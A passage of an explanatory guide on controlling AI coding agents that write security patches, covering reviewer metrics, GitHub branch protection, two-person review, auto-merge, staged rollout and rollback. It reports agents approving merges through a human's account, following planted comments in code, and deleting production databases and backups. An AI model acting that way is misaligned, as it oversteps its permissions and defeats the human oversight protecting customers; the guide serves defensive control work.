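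The first measure needs a record of when the reviewer opened the change. Time since the request arrived can't be used instead, because it mostly reflects time spent in the queue, as it may have in Yu and colleagues' results. If a reviewer spends four minutes each on a 20-line patch and a 900-line patch, someone should ask how they checked the longer one.

If reviewers catch 12 faults in a quarter and 8 others turn up after release, the third measure, the share of known faults caught in review, is 60%. The true share is probably lower because some released faults remain undiscovered. Recent months will also look better than they were until customers have had time to find the problems.

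Long runs of comments can distort the fourth, so *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on each request. The wording of comments is a poor guide to reviewers' attention. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested four common measures of wording, such as how technical or varied the language was, and found that none declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, even though approvals rose.

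All of these measures assume that a person made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that 71 of 263 merges at Bashi AI, a London startup, had no approval except one that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A company has to exclude such approvals before it measures its reviewers.

### The case for removing the reviewer

Some people argue that poor human review adds delay without adding safety, and Anthropic's experiment supports them more strongly than its headline figures do. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands by itself, and the testers stopped only 6 of those it allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have interrupted people for every ordinary command.

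Results from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also ran the study and sells the product. Still, an approval step that catches almost nothing leaves a vulnerability open while the request waits for review, and can make colleagues believe that someone has checked.

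The argument is convincing for routine commands, where an automated check can use the command and the user's instructions to assess the danger. It is much weaker for patches like the invoice patch, whose correctness depends on facts outside the code. Manji's two engineers similarly said that review mattered when reviewers tested a change against something outside the changed lines. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

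Before dropping an approval step, the company should find out why it has caught so little. If reviewers have rejected none of the last 300 dependency updates, the updates may be reliable or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. The company can test this by planting faults in some of the updates sent for review. If the reviewers catch the faults, their clean record is good evidence that the updates are safe enough to go through without individual approval. If they miss them, the record is weak evidence about the updates, and the company needs either a better check or a reviewer with more time.

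## Preventing an AI agent from merging its own changes

An approval only protects customers if the agent can't merge a patch without it. The invoice company's policy requires two people to approve the invoice patch, but if the rule is only written down, any account with permission to merge can still merge the patch without approval. The company has to enforce the rule in its code host, the service that stores the code and controls who can change it. The examples here use GitHub, a widely used host.

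### Why an instruction is not enough

The simplest control is to instruct the agent never to merge. As in the sandbox, this reduces the risk but doesn't make merging impossible, because the agent can make a mistake or follow a comment planted in the code it reads. If an agent ignored the instruction once in every 1,000 pull requests, a batch of 2,000 would produce two unauthorised merges on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one.

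A code host enforces merge permissions by checking which account sent a merge request and what that account is allowed to do. If the account can't merge, the host rejects the request, whatever the agent's reasons for making it. In AISI's July test, for example, the agent could only propose its malicious code to the public project, and the maintainer refused it.

Many agents also come with their own list of permitted commands. The list is stronger than an instruction because a program enforces it, but it may not be precise enough. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) gives an example from the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. One rule covers opening, merging and closing pull requests, so an administrator can't use the list to let the agent open them without also letting it merge and close them. The code host can control these permissions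 separately.

### The settings, in order

The invoice company starts by giving the agent its own account. An agent that works through an engineer's account has all of that engineer's rights, and the host can't distinguish the agent's approvals from the engineer's. As a result, 71 merges at Bashi AI had only an agent's approval, recorded under the technical lead's name. Czarniak recommends linking each agent's account to a person who is accountable for it. GitHub makes this link in every commit (saved change) by Copilot cloud agent, the version of Copilot that works on tasks by itself. It lists Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and signs the commit so that others can check that nobody has altered it.

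The account then needs a token, a credential that programs use to reach the host. Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review. A branch is a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main code until someone merges it. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't use its token to change the company's other code. If the host can't limit a token to one branch, branch rules must block the agent from changing the others. An hour is a reasonable lifetime, because the controller that runs the sandbox can request another token when the agent needs one.

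Next, the company adds a protection rule to the main branch so that changes can enter only through a pull request with the required approvals. Without this rule, anyone who can write to the GitHub repository can merge into the branch at any time. GitHub's *About protected branches* also describes an optional list of the people and apps that can push, or upload, changes to the branch. The company leaves the agent off this list so that it can't merge even an approved patch. This matters most where merging also deploys the patch, because a person should decide when to deploy.

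The company then names code owners, the people who must approve changes to particular files. For the code that decides who can see an invoice, it names two engineers from the invoice team. It also sets the number of required approvals to two. GitHub counts approvals only from people with write access, and the customer support colleague who remembers the accountants may not have it. That colleague can still check the list of 32 combinations and leave a comment, which the engineers can wait for before approving.

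Neither the agent nor the person who asked for the patch should be able to give an approval required to merge it. GitHub enforces this for Copilot, but a company that uses another agent may have to enforce it separately.

Any new change should cancel earlier approvals. GitHub can record which changes a reviewer approved and dismiss the approval if the changes later differ. A more lenient setting keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest version. GitHub considers dismissal safer for companies worried about unapproved content entering an approved pull request. The invoice company turns on both settings, because an engineer who amends the agent's patch could otherwise approve their own amendment.

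Dismissing approvals adds some reviewing time. Approvals can also lapse when the pull request takes in new changes from the main branch, so reviewers on a busy project may have to approve the same patch twice. A merge queue reduces this problem by testing each approved patch against the latest main code and the patches ahead of it, so the author doesn't have to update the pull request first.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change any of these settings or the test workflows, the files that tell the host which tests to run, so it shouldn't have an administrator role. Since workflow files sit in the same repository as the code, the company also makes the security team their code owner. It does the same for the file that lists the code owners and, as GitHub recommends, for the files that configure the agent.

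By default, GitHub doesn't run test workflows on Copilot's changes until a person has reviewed them and approved the run, because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators have been able to skip this step since March 2026. Skipping it lets the agent find and fix its own test failures before a reviewer opens the patch. The invoice company could safely skip approval if its test machines held no secrets and couldn't reach the live service. Otherwise, someone should check whether the patch changes a workflow file before the tests run.

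A few of GitHub's other defaults also need attention:

| Default on a protected branch | What the invoice company does |
|---|---|
| The rules don't apply to administrators. | It applies them to administrators too. |
| If a reviewer who has asked for changes is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. | It lets only the code owners dismiss reviews. |
| GitHub accepts a required test result from any account with write access. | It names its own test system as the only accepted source. |
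| A skipped test counts as a pass. | It makes sure that no condition in the workflow can skip the invoice tests. |
| Only one branch protection rule applies at a time, even if several match the branch. | It uses rulesets, GitHub's newer alternative. |

### Who counts as the second person

Under the two-person rule, two different people must agree to a change before it enters the main code. The rule makes it harder for a dishonest employee, or someone with a stolen account, to change the software alone. With an AI agent, one engineer can ask for a patch, have the agent write it and then approve it, so only one person has agreed to the change.

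SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how well an organisation protects the software it produces. The highest of the four levels in its *Source* requirements calls for two-person review, meaning that two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent can't be one. Both trusted persons must agree to the final version, including any changes made during the review.

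When an engineer prompts an agent and then approves its patch, only one person is involved, even though the host shows two accounts. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who asked Copilot for a pull request doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, so another reviewer must approve it.

It is less clear whether two people have agreed to a patch when one engineer prompts the agent and a colleague approves the result. SLSA's requirements don't specify whether prompting an agent counts as uploading its work. If it does, the engineer and the colleague count as two people, even though the colleague may be the only one who has read the code. A sensible rule for the invoice company is to count the requester only if they have read the patch and submitted it for review themselves. Copilot makes this easy to arrange because it opens its pull requests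 as drafts and can't mark them as ready for review.

Suppose the company has three engineers, Ruth, Omar and Ines. Under this rule, the count works out as follows:

| What happens | Who counts | Are there two people? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth prompts the agent and approves its patch. | Ruth | No |
| Ruth prompts the agent, reads the patch and submits it. Omar approves it. | Ruth and Omar | Yes |
| Ruth prompts the agent but doesn't read the patch. Omar approves it. | Omar | No |
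| Ruth prompts the agent, reads the patch and submits it. A second AI agent approves it. | Ruth | No |
| A scheduled job that Ruth created starts the agent. Omar approves the patch. | Omar | No |
| The same job starts the agent. Omar and Ines approve the patch. | Omar and Ines | Yes |
| The same job starts the agent. Omar amends the patch and approves his own version. | Omar | No |

GitHub can't detect whether Ruth has read a patch. If the company required only one approval, Omar's would be enough to merge a patch that only he had read. Requiring two approvals solves this, but two full reviews of the 2,000 pull requests in the earlier example would take 560 hours instead of 280. The invoice company requires two approvals only for its riskier merges, so the rest meet SLSA's highest level only if the requester has also read the patch.

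Scheduled jobs can also reduce the number of people able to approve patches, because GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve them. If Ruth creates every scheduled job, she can't approve any of the resulting patches, and a team of three has no spare reviewer when Omar or Ines is away. It would be better for a manager who doesn't review code to create the jobs.

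An agent from another supplier may open pull requests under its own account without giving the host the name of the person who prompted it. The host would then have no basis for rejecting that person's approval. The controller has a record of who started the job, so the company can add a required test that compares that name with the approvers' names.

In September 2026, GitHub announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot, can approve pull requests (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts the same as a teammate's, so a patch could qualify for merging without human approval on a branch that requires one approval. The announcement doesn't cover whether Copilot can approve a patch it wrote, so a company should test this before turning the feature on.

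Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, and documentation might be a reasonable place to start. For the invoice code, the company can leave approvals off and still get Copilot's assessment of whether a pull request is ready to approve, which every Copilot review now includes. This assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements by itself.

When a patch is urgent, an administrator may want to turn off the two-person rule for ten minutes. SLSA requires organisations to enforce their controls continuously from Level 3 up. If a change enters the main branch while a control is off, the organisation has to restart its record for that control. It is better to keep the rule on and have a second approver on call.

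### Dependency updates that merge automatically

Software projects have let programs merge library updates for years. When a library that a project uses has a new release, tools such as GitHub's Dependabot and the open-source Renovate open a pull request that changes the version number. Many projects merge these requests automatically once the tests pass.

GitHub has offered automatic merging since 2020. According to its *Pull request auto-merge public beta* (2020), the feature works only on branches with required reviews or tests, and merges a pull request when all the requirements are met. If the branch requires a person's approval, the pull request still waits for it, so fully automatic merging needs an exception to that requirement.

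SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, and gives Dependabot as an example. The exemption applies only in explicitly defined contexts, and only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent that writes patches probably doesn't qualify, because one person can change its output by rewording a prompt or planting a comment in the code it reads, even if nobody can change its software alone. Dependabot's version updates are also much narrower than patches, and an ordinary program can confirm that the pull request changes nothing else.

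Automatic merging saves time and closes known flaws sooner. If the invoice company receives 60 updates a week and an engineer spends ten minutes on each, it saves ten hours a week. It can also merge a fix on a Friday night, when attackers may already be studying the newly published fix.

The main danger is a poisoned release, a version of a real library to which an attacker has added malicious code, for example by taking over a maintainer's account. Tests are poor protection because they check whether the library still works, and a poisoned one may work perfectly. Running the tests also runs the library's code, so the test machines need the same isolation as an exploit sandbox. A human approver may also miss the malicious code, because the pull request may show only a version number changing from 4.1.2 to 4.1.3, while the code itself is in a package that the approver never opens.

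Waiting helps more, and both tools can hold back a release until it reaches a minimum age. With a seven-day wait, a poisoned release that someone discovers and withdraws after two days never reaches the company. This protection depends on other people examining or installing the release sooner, so it would be weaker if every company waited. Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, so the invoice company should send any update that fixes a published vulnerability to an engineer immediately. The engineer confirms that the library's maintainers have announced the release and that the advisory is real, then merges the update without waiting.

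For everything else, the company could allow an automatic merge if the update meets all of these conditions:

- The pull request changes only version numbers and the files that record them.
- The update is a minor one that isn't supposed to change how the library is used.
- The release is at least seven days old.
- Every required test has run and passed on a machine without secrets.
- The package comes from a central store that screens outside code, as Czarniak recommends for all third-party libraries.
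- The library plays no part in login, permissions, payments or encryption.

The last condition excludes the library with the invoice flaw. Its maintainers might add a stricter version of the missing check than the company did, and an automatic update would then replace the company's version and lock out the accountants. The test of 32 combinations should catch this, but a person should also review the update.

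The invoice company needs to confirm that each required test actually examines these updates. Anthropic offers a plugin that can scan pull requests for vulnerabilities and block a merge. Anthropic's sample workflow passes pull requests from Dependabot without scanning them, and Anthropic tells users to review those changes themselves. If the invoice company copied the sample and relied on its result, it would merge updates that neither a person nor the scanner had examined.

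### What current products do unasked

A company that buys a security agent needs to know which steps the product takes without a person starting them. The vendors' own documentation gives these answers for four products:

| Product | Scans unasked? | Runs an exploit unasked? | Opens a pull request unasked? | Merges unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Autofix | No. It works on alerts from separate scanners. | No. It reruns the scanner on its fix. | No. It opens a draft after someone assigns it an alert. | No |
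| Claude Security | Yes, when new commits arrive | No. Claude reviews its own findings. | No. A person clicks "Fix" to start work on a patch. | No |
| Codex Security | Yes, commit by commit | Yes. It tries to reproduce likely flaws in isolation. | No. It proposes a patch that can become a pull request. | No |
| CodeMender | No. A developer or the company's own pipeline starts it. | No. Testing a flaw is a separate command. | No. It produces a local patch for a developer to approve and commit. | No |

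GitHub's Agentic Autofix has been in public preview since July 2026. Assigning an alert to Copilot is the only human step before the draft pull request appears. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* says that the agent checks its fix by rerunning CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, with a standard set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a company's custom queries. A clean scan shows only that the scanner no longer reports the flaw, which is weaker evidence than an exploit failing against the patched code.

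Claude Security has no fixed scan schedule; the timing depends on how risky and complex the new changes are. One example in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* is a request that returns someone else's order, the same kind of flaw as the one in the invoice service. The product automatically marks a finding as fixed when it detects the fix in the code, and reopens the finding if the problem returns. A company that uses this status to close tickets should rerun the proof of concept before closing them.

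Codex Security does the most without being asked, since it both scans and tests. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the test as an attempt to reproduce a potential vulnerability in an isolated environment before showing it to the user. Connecting a repository therefore amounts to approving future exploit runs against that code, and whoever connects it should have the authority to approve them. The tool only proposes a patch. For companies that want an automatic security review of every pull request, OpenAI provides a sample workflow whose scanning job can read the repository but not change it. OpenAI suggests starting with advisory comments and checking the results before requiring the review for merging.

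CodeMender, the Google agent that also sends patches to open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz, has been available to companies in preview since 21 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* explains that the exploits run on the customer's machines, so the customer must provide the isolation. CodeMender checks its own patches but doesn't push them to the repository. The product page lists pull requests among CodeMender's outputs, but more detailed answers on the same page describe local patches that a developer must approve before committing.

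As sold, none of the four products merges a patch unasked, but other features can change that. GitHub also offers Agent Merge, which a user can turn on for a pull request in the Copilot app. According to GitHub, the agent then fixes whatever is blocking the request and merges it as soon as GitHub allows. It keeps running in the background, even after the app restarts. The agent has to wait for both approvals on a branch that requires two, but it may be able to merge immediately on an unprotected branch.

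The company's branch rules therefore matter more than its choice of product. GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira similarly told Help Net Security that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its fixes, while customers decide what gets merged.

### Testing that the host refuses

Settings that look correct can still fail to block a merge, for example because the agent's account belongs to a team with more rights than anyone remembered. Before the invoice company lets the agent work on real code, it should try to merge a change from the agent's account and confirm that the host blocks it.

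The test uses a separate repository that contains only a few text files. An administrator applies the same ruleset to this repository and the real one, so a pass in the test repository is some evidence that the rules work in the real one. As in the sandbox checks, a person or an ordinary script uses the agent's account and token to make each attempt in the agent's place.

| Attempt | Result needed to pass |
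|---|---|
| With the agent's token, add a line to a text file on the agent's own branch and open a pull request. | Both actions work. |
| With the agent's token, merge the pull request before anyone approves it. | The host refuses. |
| Approve the pull request from the agent's account. | The host refuses, or the approval doesn't count. |
| Have the requester and one other person approve it. | The host still asks for another approval. |
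| Have a second eligible person approve it, then merge with the agent's token. | The host refuses, because the agent isn't on the list of accounts that can push to the main branch. |
| Add another line with the agent's token. | The earlier approvals no longer count. |
| In a second pull request, add a comment to a test workflow file. | The host asks for the security team's approval. |
| With the agent's token, try to edit the branch rules. | The host refuses. |
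| With the agent's token, try to write to a different repository. | The host refuses. |
| Have two eligible people approve the final version of the first pull request, and have one of them merge it. | The merge works. |
| Use the agent's token after it should have expired. | The host refuses. |

The first attempt shows that the token works, so an expired token can't explain the later refusals. The successful merge near the end shows that the rules still let people do their jobs. The tester should also read the reason for each refusal, because a network error would stop the merge without showing anything about the rules. When someone tries to merge a pull request with a missing or negative review, GitHub returns an error that includes the words "Protected branch update failed".

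Each refusal must also appear in a log, with the agent's account, the action, the branch and the time. Some hosts may not record requests they refuse. In that case, the controller can send the agent's requests to the host and record each one with the reply. In normal use, the agent should never try to merge, so a refused merge should alert the engineer on duty and pause the agent until someone finds the cause.

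The company repeats the test whenever it changes the rules, the agent's account or the supplier. It also repeats the test every month, because code hosts add features that can affect who can approve or merge, as GitHub did with Copilot's approvals.

If a merge succeeds when it should have failed, the company cancels the agent's token and doesn't let the agent work on real code until the company has corrected the rule and a rerun of the whole test passes. If the agent has already been working in the real repository, someone also searches the main branch's history for merges under the agent's account and reviews each one as if it were a new pull request.

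## Releasing a patch to production

Customers are still exposed after two people approve the invoice patch and one of them merges it, because the live service runs the old code until the company deploys the new version. The pressure to remove people from the process is strongest at this step, because a finished fix has to wait if the approver is asleep, and several governments now advise organisations to install updates automatically. Whether that advice applies depends largely on who wrote the patch.

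### Suppliers' updates and the company's own patches

A supplier normally tests an update before releasing it. Thousands of customers then install it at about the same time, so someone usually notices a fault quickly. The invoice patch has run only in the company's own sandbox and tests, so the company's customers will be the first to find any faults those tests missed.

Czarniak distinguishes patches for bought software from patches for a company's own code. Handling known flaws in bought software mainly means ranking the updates and installing them on time. For a company's own code, he limits agents to pull requests and wants an engineer to review each one before merging. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, makes a similar distinction. It advises organisations to apply suppliers' security updates as quickly as possible. For flaws that AI finds in their own code, it recommends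 filtering out false positives, ranking the rest and fixing root causes.

Advice to update automatically is a good reason to install a browser update overnight, but a weak reason to deploy an AI agent's change to the code that controls who can see an invoice.

The company runs a modified copy of the invoice library, so it should treat even an official fix as a patch to its own code.

### Approving the deployment

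The merge reviewers have already decided that the code is right. The deployment approver decides whether this is a safe time to release it and whether the company could recover from a mistake. That means checking a few facts that aren't in the code:

- The build about to go out is the one that passed the tests.
- The patch doesn't alter stored data, or the company has a separate plan for that data.
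- Someone has rehearsed the return to the old version.
- An engineer is on duty for the whole release and knows how to stop it.
- No other release is running that would make a fault hard to trace.

Under the company's policy, the invoice patch needs one approver for the first 1% of systems and two for the rest, because it changes permissions. The approval covers one build and one release plan, and lapses if either changes. An ordinary deployment program then carries out the plan with its own credentials, so the agent never needs access to production.

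A separate approval for deployment can add a long wait for no benefit. In the slow timetable for the invoice flaw, the merged patch waited 22 hours for deployment while nobody checked anything. If the two merge reviewers are also allowed to approve deployment, they can make both decisions in one sitting.

### Releasing in stages

The invoice company could release the patch to 1% of its systems, then 10%, then 50% and then all of them, watching each stage for an hour, for a total of four hours. The value of releasing in stages depends on health measures, the readings that show whether the updated systems are working normally.

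Suppose customers request 20,000 invoices an hour, and the service normally refuses 0.5% of those requests. Accountants make 3% of the requests, and the agent's original patch would lock them all out. At the 1% stage, the updated systems handle 200 requests an hour, so refusals there rise from about 1 to about 7. Across the whole service they rise from 100 to 106, which would be easy to miss. The company should therefore compare the refusal rate on the updated systems with the rate on the others instead of watching the total.

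If the limit is five refusals in an hour, a good patch would reach it by chance about once in 270 hours, while the faulty patch would reach it in about 83% of hours. If this stage missed the fault, the next would probably catch it, because at 10% the fault causes about 70 refusals an hour instead of the normal 10. These figures depend on accountants using the service at a steady rate. If most of them log in at the end of the month, a patch released in the second week could pass every stage and still lock them out.

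A measure that goes over its limit can trigger a halt or a rollback. A halt stops the release from spreading and leaves the patch where it is. A rollback returns the updated systems to the old code. For the 1% stage, the company might set these limits:

| Measure on the updated systems | Limit | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Server errors | Twice the rate on the other systems | Rollback |
| Time to return an invoice | 50% longer than on the other systems | Halt |
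| Accounts refused an invoice | Five in an hour | Halt, and the engineer on duty checks which accounts they were |
| Changes to stored records | Any change that the old code would not have made | Rollback, and the engineer on duty checks the records |

Refusals trigger only a halt because a correct patch also refuses requests. If they triggered a rollback, an attacker who kept trying the old exploit could make the company remove the fix. Counting accounts instead of requests also stops one persistent attacker from using up the limit.

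Czarniak recommends automated rollback because AI-written patches can cause regressions even after human review and testing. The limits and the halt control should be in the deployment program, where the agent can't change them. Anyone on duty, including customer support, should be able to halt a release without asking permission. Only the deployment approver should be able to restart it, so that they can first find out what went wrong.

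### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the previous code, but it doesn't restore data the new code has changed, recover an invoice the wrong customer has downloaded or recall an email. Restoring a backup repairs some of the damage but discards every legitimate change made since the backup, so customers could lose that day's invoices.

Suppose a different fix for the invoice flaw replaced the table that links accountants to their clients. If the new code converted the old table and then deleted it, the old code would have nothing to read after a rollback. A safer plan splits the change into two releases. The first adds the new table and keeps the old one up to date. The second deletes the old table some weeks later, when nobody expects to need it. The policy requires two approvers for both releases because they alter stored data.

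Rolling back also reopens the flaw. If the fix is already public, attackers can study it while the company runs the vulnerable code again. The deployment program should therefore turn on a temporary block, such as refusing the faulty type of request, before it restores the old version. Customers lose one feature for a few hours, but the flaw stays closed.

### Confirming that the flaw is gone

Some systems may still run the old code after a deployment finishes. A standby server may have been offline during the release, or an older version of the service may still be running for customers who haven't updated their app. The company should list every running copy and compare its build number with the approved one.

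It then reruns the proof of concept in the sandbox against the deployed build, using the live service's settings. A final test on the live service, with two company-owned accounts and one made-up invoice, would be more direct. The expected result is a refusal, but the policy still requires two approvers because, if the patch failed, the test would be a working exploit on a production system.

Patching the flaw also doesn't show whether someone exploited it earlier. The invoice company can search its logs for successful downloads by accounts that had no permission to see the invoice. In June 2026, CISA made a similar check mandatory for US federal civilian agencies, which must determine in specified cases whether an attacker compromised a system before it was patched.

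### The case for speed

People who argue for faster patching most often cite Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimated it at minus 7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of 63 days for 2018 and minus 1 day for 2024.

Time-to-exploit counts the days from the release of a patch to the first known attack. An attack before the patch counts as a negative number, so the mean is negative when the early attacks outweigh the late ones. Take five invented flaws, which attackers first exploited 40, 15 and 5 days before the patch and 5 and 20 days after it:

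(−40 − 15 − 5 + 5 + 20) ÷ 5 = −35 ÷ 5 = −7

The mean is minus 7 days, but attackers attacked two of the five flaws only after the patch. Without the first flaw, which was attacked very early, the mean would be about plus 1 day.

The real distribution is mixed in the same way. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that, of 138 flaws that became public in 2023, attackers exploited 97 before a patch existed and 41 afterwards. The mean that year was still plus 5 days. The fall since then probably doesn't come from more attacks before a patch, because Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws exploited that way in 2025, down from 100 in 2023. Attackers may instead be starting earlier, or exploiting flaws sooner after a patch is published.

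The mean also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority. Where an attack came before the patch, faster deployment could not have prevented it. Deploying quickly still protects against later attackers. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards. An organisation that installed the patch on the first day might have avoided those three.

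The figure is little help in deciding how long a review of the company's own code may take, because it measures time from a supplier's release of a patch. It is a better argument for using temporary blocks and checking the logs. Czarniak cites the same figure and still keeps the engineer's review.

Governments have responded mainly by asking organisations to install suppliers' updates faster. On 1 May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's NCSC warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that he advised organisations to automate updates where possible and start with internet-facing systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, the advice includes using hot patching, which installs a fix without a restart, where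 this doesn't disrupt the service.

The NCSC allows for some caution when releasing patches. Paganini (2026) notes in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* that the agency's "update by default" approach makes exceptions for safety-critical systems. Earlier NCSC guidance, as The Stack reported, told organisations to test updates on their own systems and consider phased rollouts. It allowed five days for routine updates to internet-facing services.

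The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for automated patch deployment "where feasible", to reduce delays and human error. It also calls for streamlined approval processes and for testing patches in isolated environments before deployment. The invoice company could follow this advice and keep its approvers, as long as they respond quickly.

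The strictest US patching deadline is three days. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, this deadline applies when a flaw is on a publicly exposed system, attackers are already exploiting it, they can fully automate the attack, and the flaw lets them take control. At one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into this group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A two-hour review would use less than 3% of the three days.

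In the same article, CISA officials cited a median of 43 days for organisations to fully fix vulnerabilities on the agency's list of actively exploited flaws. Removing a review that takes a few hours would barely shorten that time.

### The case for delay

The best-known deployment failure, which involved no AI, happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

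CrowdStrike's faulty configuration update passed the company's own checks because the program that checked it had a bug. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of the software still received the file, because that setting didn't cover configuration updates. An approver at an airline would have had little chance of spotting the error. A staged release would have exposed it on a small number of machines, and CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for these files. Automatic updating is much safer when the supplier or the customer releases updates in stages.

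Coding agents have since caused or contributed to failures, though the early reports aren't always reliable. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder, Jer Crane, said the agent did this with a single command to the cloud host, Railway. The agent was trying to fix a credential problem and assumed the deletion would affect only a test environment. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that the backups were on the same storage as the live data and that PocketOS had permanently lost about three months of records.

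Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said the company had since recovered PocketOS's database with all its data. The agent had found a long-lived token on disk and used it to reach an interface that deleted data immediately. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, and the company has now extended that delay to the interface the agent used.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026 that ended less well. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data.

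The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that an AI coding tool deleted and recreated a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon instead blames a misconfigured access role and says any developer tool or person could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only one cost-reporting service in one region. Both accounts could be true, since a role with too many permissions lets a tool do more damage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

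In March 2026, the argument extended to Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports the Financial Times' claim that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that none of the recent outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, requiring a human decision would not have been enough to prevent that outage, because a person in the loop made the mistake.

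None of these reports describes an AI-written security patch that broke a service. They are stronger evidence for keeping agents out of production, storing backups separately and delaying deletions than for making every patch wait. The regressions that Trail of Bits found in its own merged patches, which had already passed human review, are closer evidence. A release process therefore has to allow for some bad patches getting through.

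### How long a review is worth waiting for

A simple break-even calculation compares what a review saves with what the delay costs. Review pays while:

share of bad patches × share caught × outage cost > hourly chance of exploitation × breach cost × hours of delay

The following inputs are invented. Suppose 5% of patches would cause an outage, reviewers catch 60% of those, and an outage costs $200,000. The review is then worth 0.05 × 0.60 × $200,000 = $6,000 per patch. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of exploiting the flaw in any hour, and a breach costs $2 million, each hour of delay costs 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $2,000. The review is therefore worth doing if it delays the patch by less than three hours.

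The delay includes time in the queue. The 46 hours that review added in the slow timetable would cost $92,000, far more than the review was worth. Under the company's rule that review of urgent flaws must start within an hour, the same review would delay the patch by at most two hours and cost at most $4,000. With these inputs, review is worth doing only if it is prompt.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

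| Change | Value of the review | Cost of an hour's delay | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $2,000 | 3 hours |
| Reviewers catch 20% of bad patches | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1 hour |
| 20% of patches are bad | $24,000 | $2,000 | 12 hours |
| A staged release limits the outage cost to $20,000 | $600 | $2,000 | 18 minutes |
| The hourly chance of exploitation is 1% | $6,000 | $20,000 | 18 minutes |
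| A temporary block reduces the chance to 0.01% | $6,000 | $200 | 30 hours |

The hourly chance of exploitation is the hardest input to estimate. At 0.1% an hour, a flaw would have about a 15% chance of exploitation within a week. That is much too high for a typical flaw, because Google found that attackers had exploited only about one in 431 flaws published in 2026. For most flaws, a review that delayed the patch by several days would therefore still be worthwhile. But even 1% an hour could be too low for a flaw that attackers are using against similar companies.

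The formula leaves out several factors. It counts a bad patch only as an outage, but a patch can also leave the flaw open while everyone believes it is fixed, or expose data itself. Both possibilities make review more valuable. The formula also omits reviewers' pay and the time needed to write a new patch after a rejection, which make review less valuable. It holds the chance of exploitation constant, although that chance may jump when the fix becomes public. Finally, it counts only the company's average losses. A business that couldn't survive a $2 million breach should give that risk more weight, and customers whose invoices leak suffer losses that don't appear in the company's accounts.

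### An emergency route

The last row of the table suggests how to handle an emergency. If the company can block the attack within minutes, it doesn't have to choose between releasing an unreviewed patch and leaving the flaw open.

Suppose that at 2:00 on Sunday, an alert shows one account downloading invoices that belong to dozens of other customers, and the invoice patch isn't live yet. The emergency route has four steps:

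1. **Block the attack.** The engineer on duty turns off the faulty type of request, using a switch that the team has already tested, and suspends the account. This is reversible and affects one feature, so the engineer can act immediately and notify others.
2. **Save the evidence.** The engineer copies the logs before anything overwrites them and starts to find out whose invoices the attacker took.
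3. **Get one approval if the block isn't enough.** An on-call approver, who must not be the person who requested the patch, confirms that the exploit fails, all 32 combinations give the right result and the patch changes no stored data. The patch then goes out in stages of ten minutes instead of an hour.
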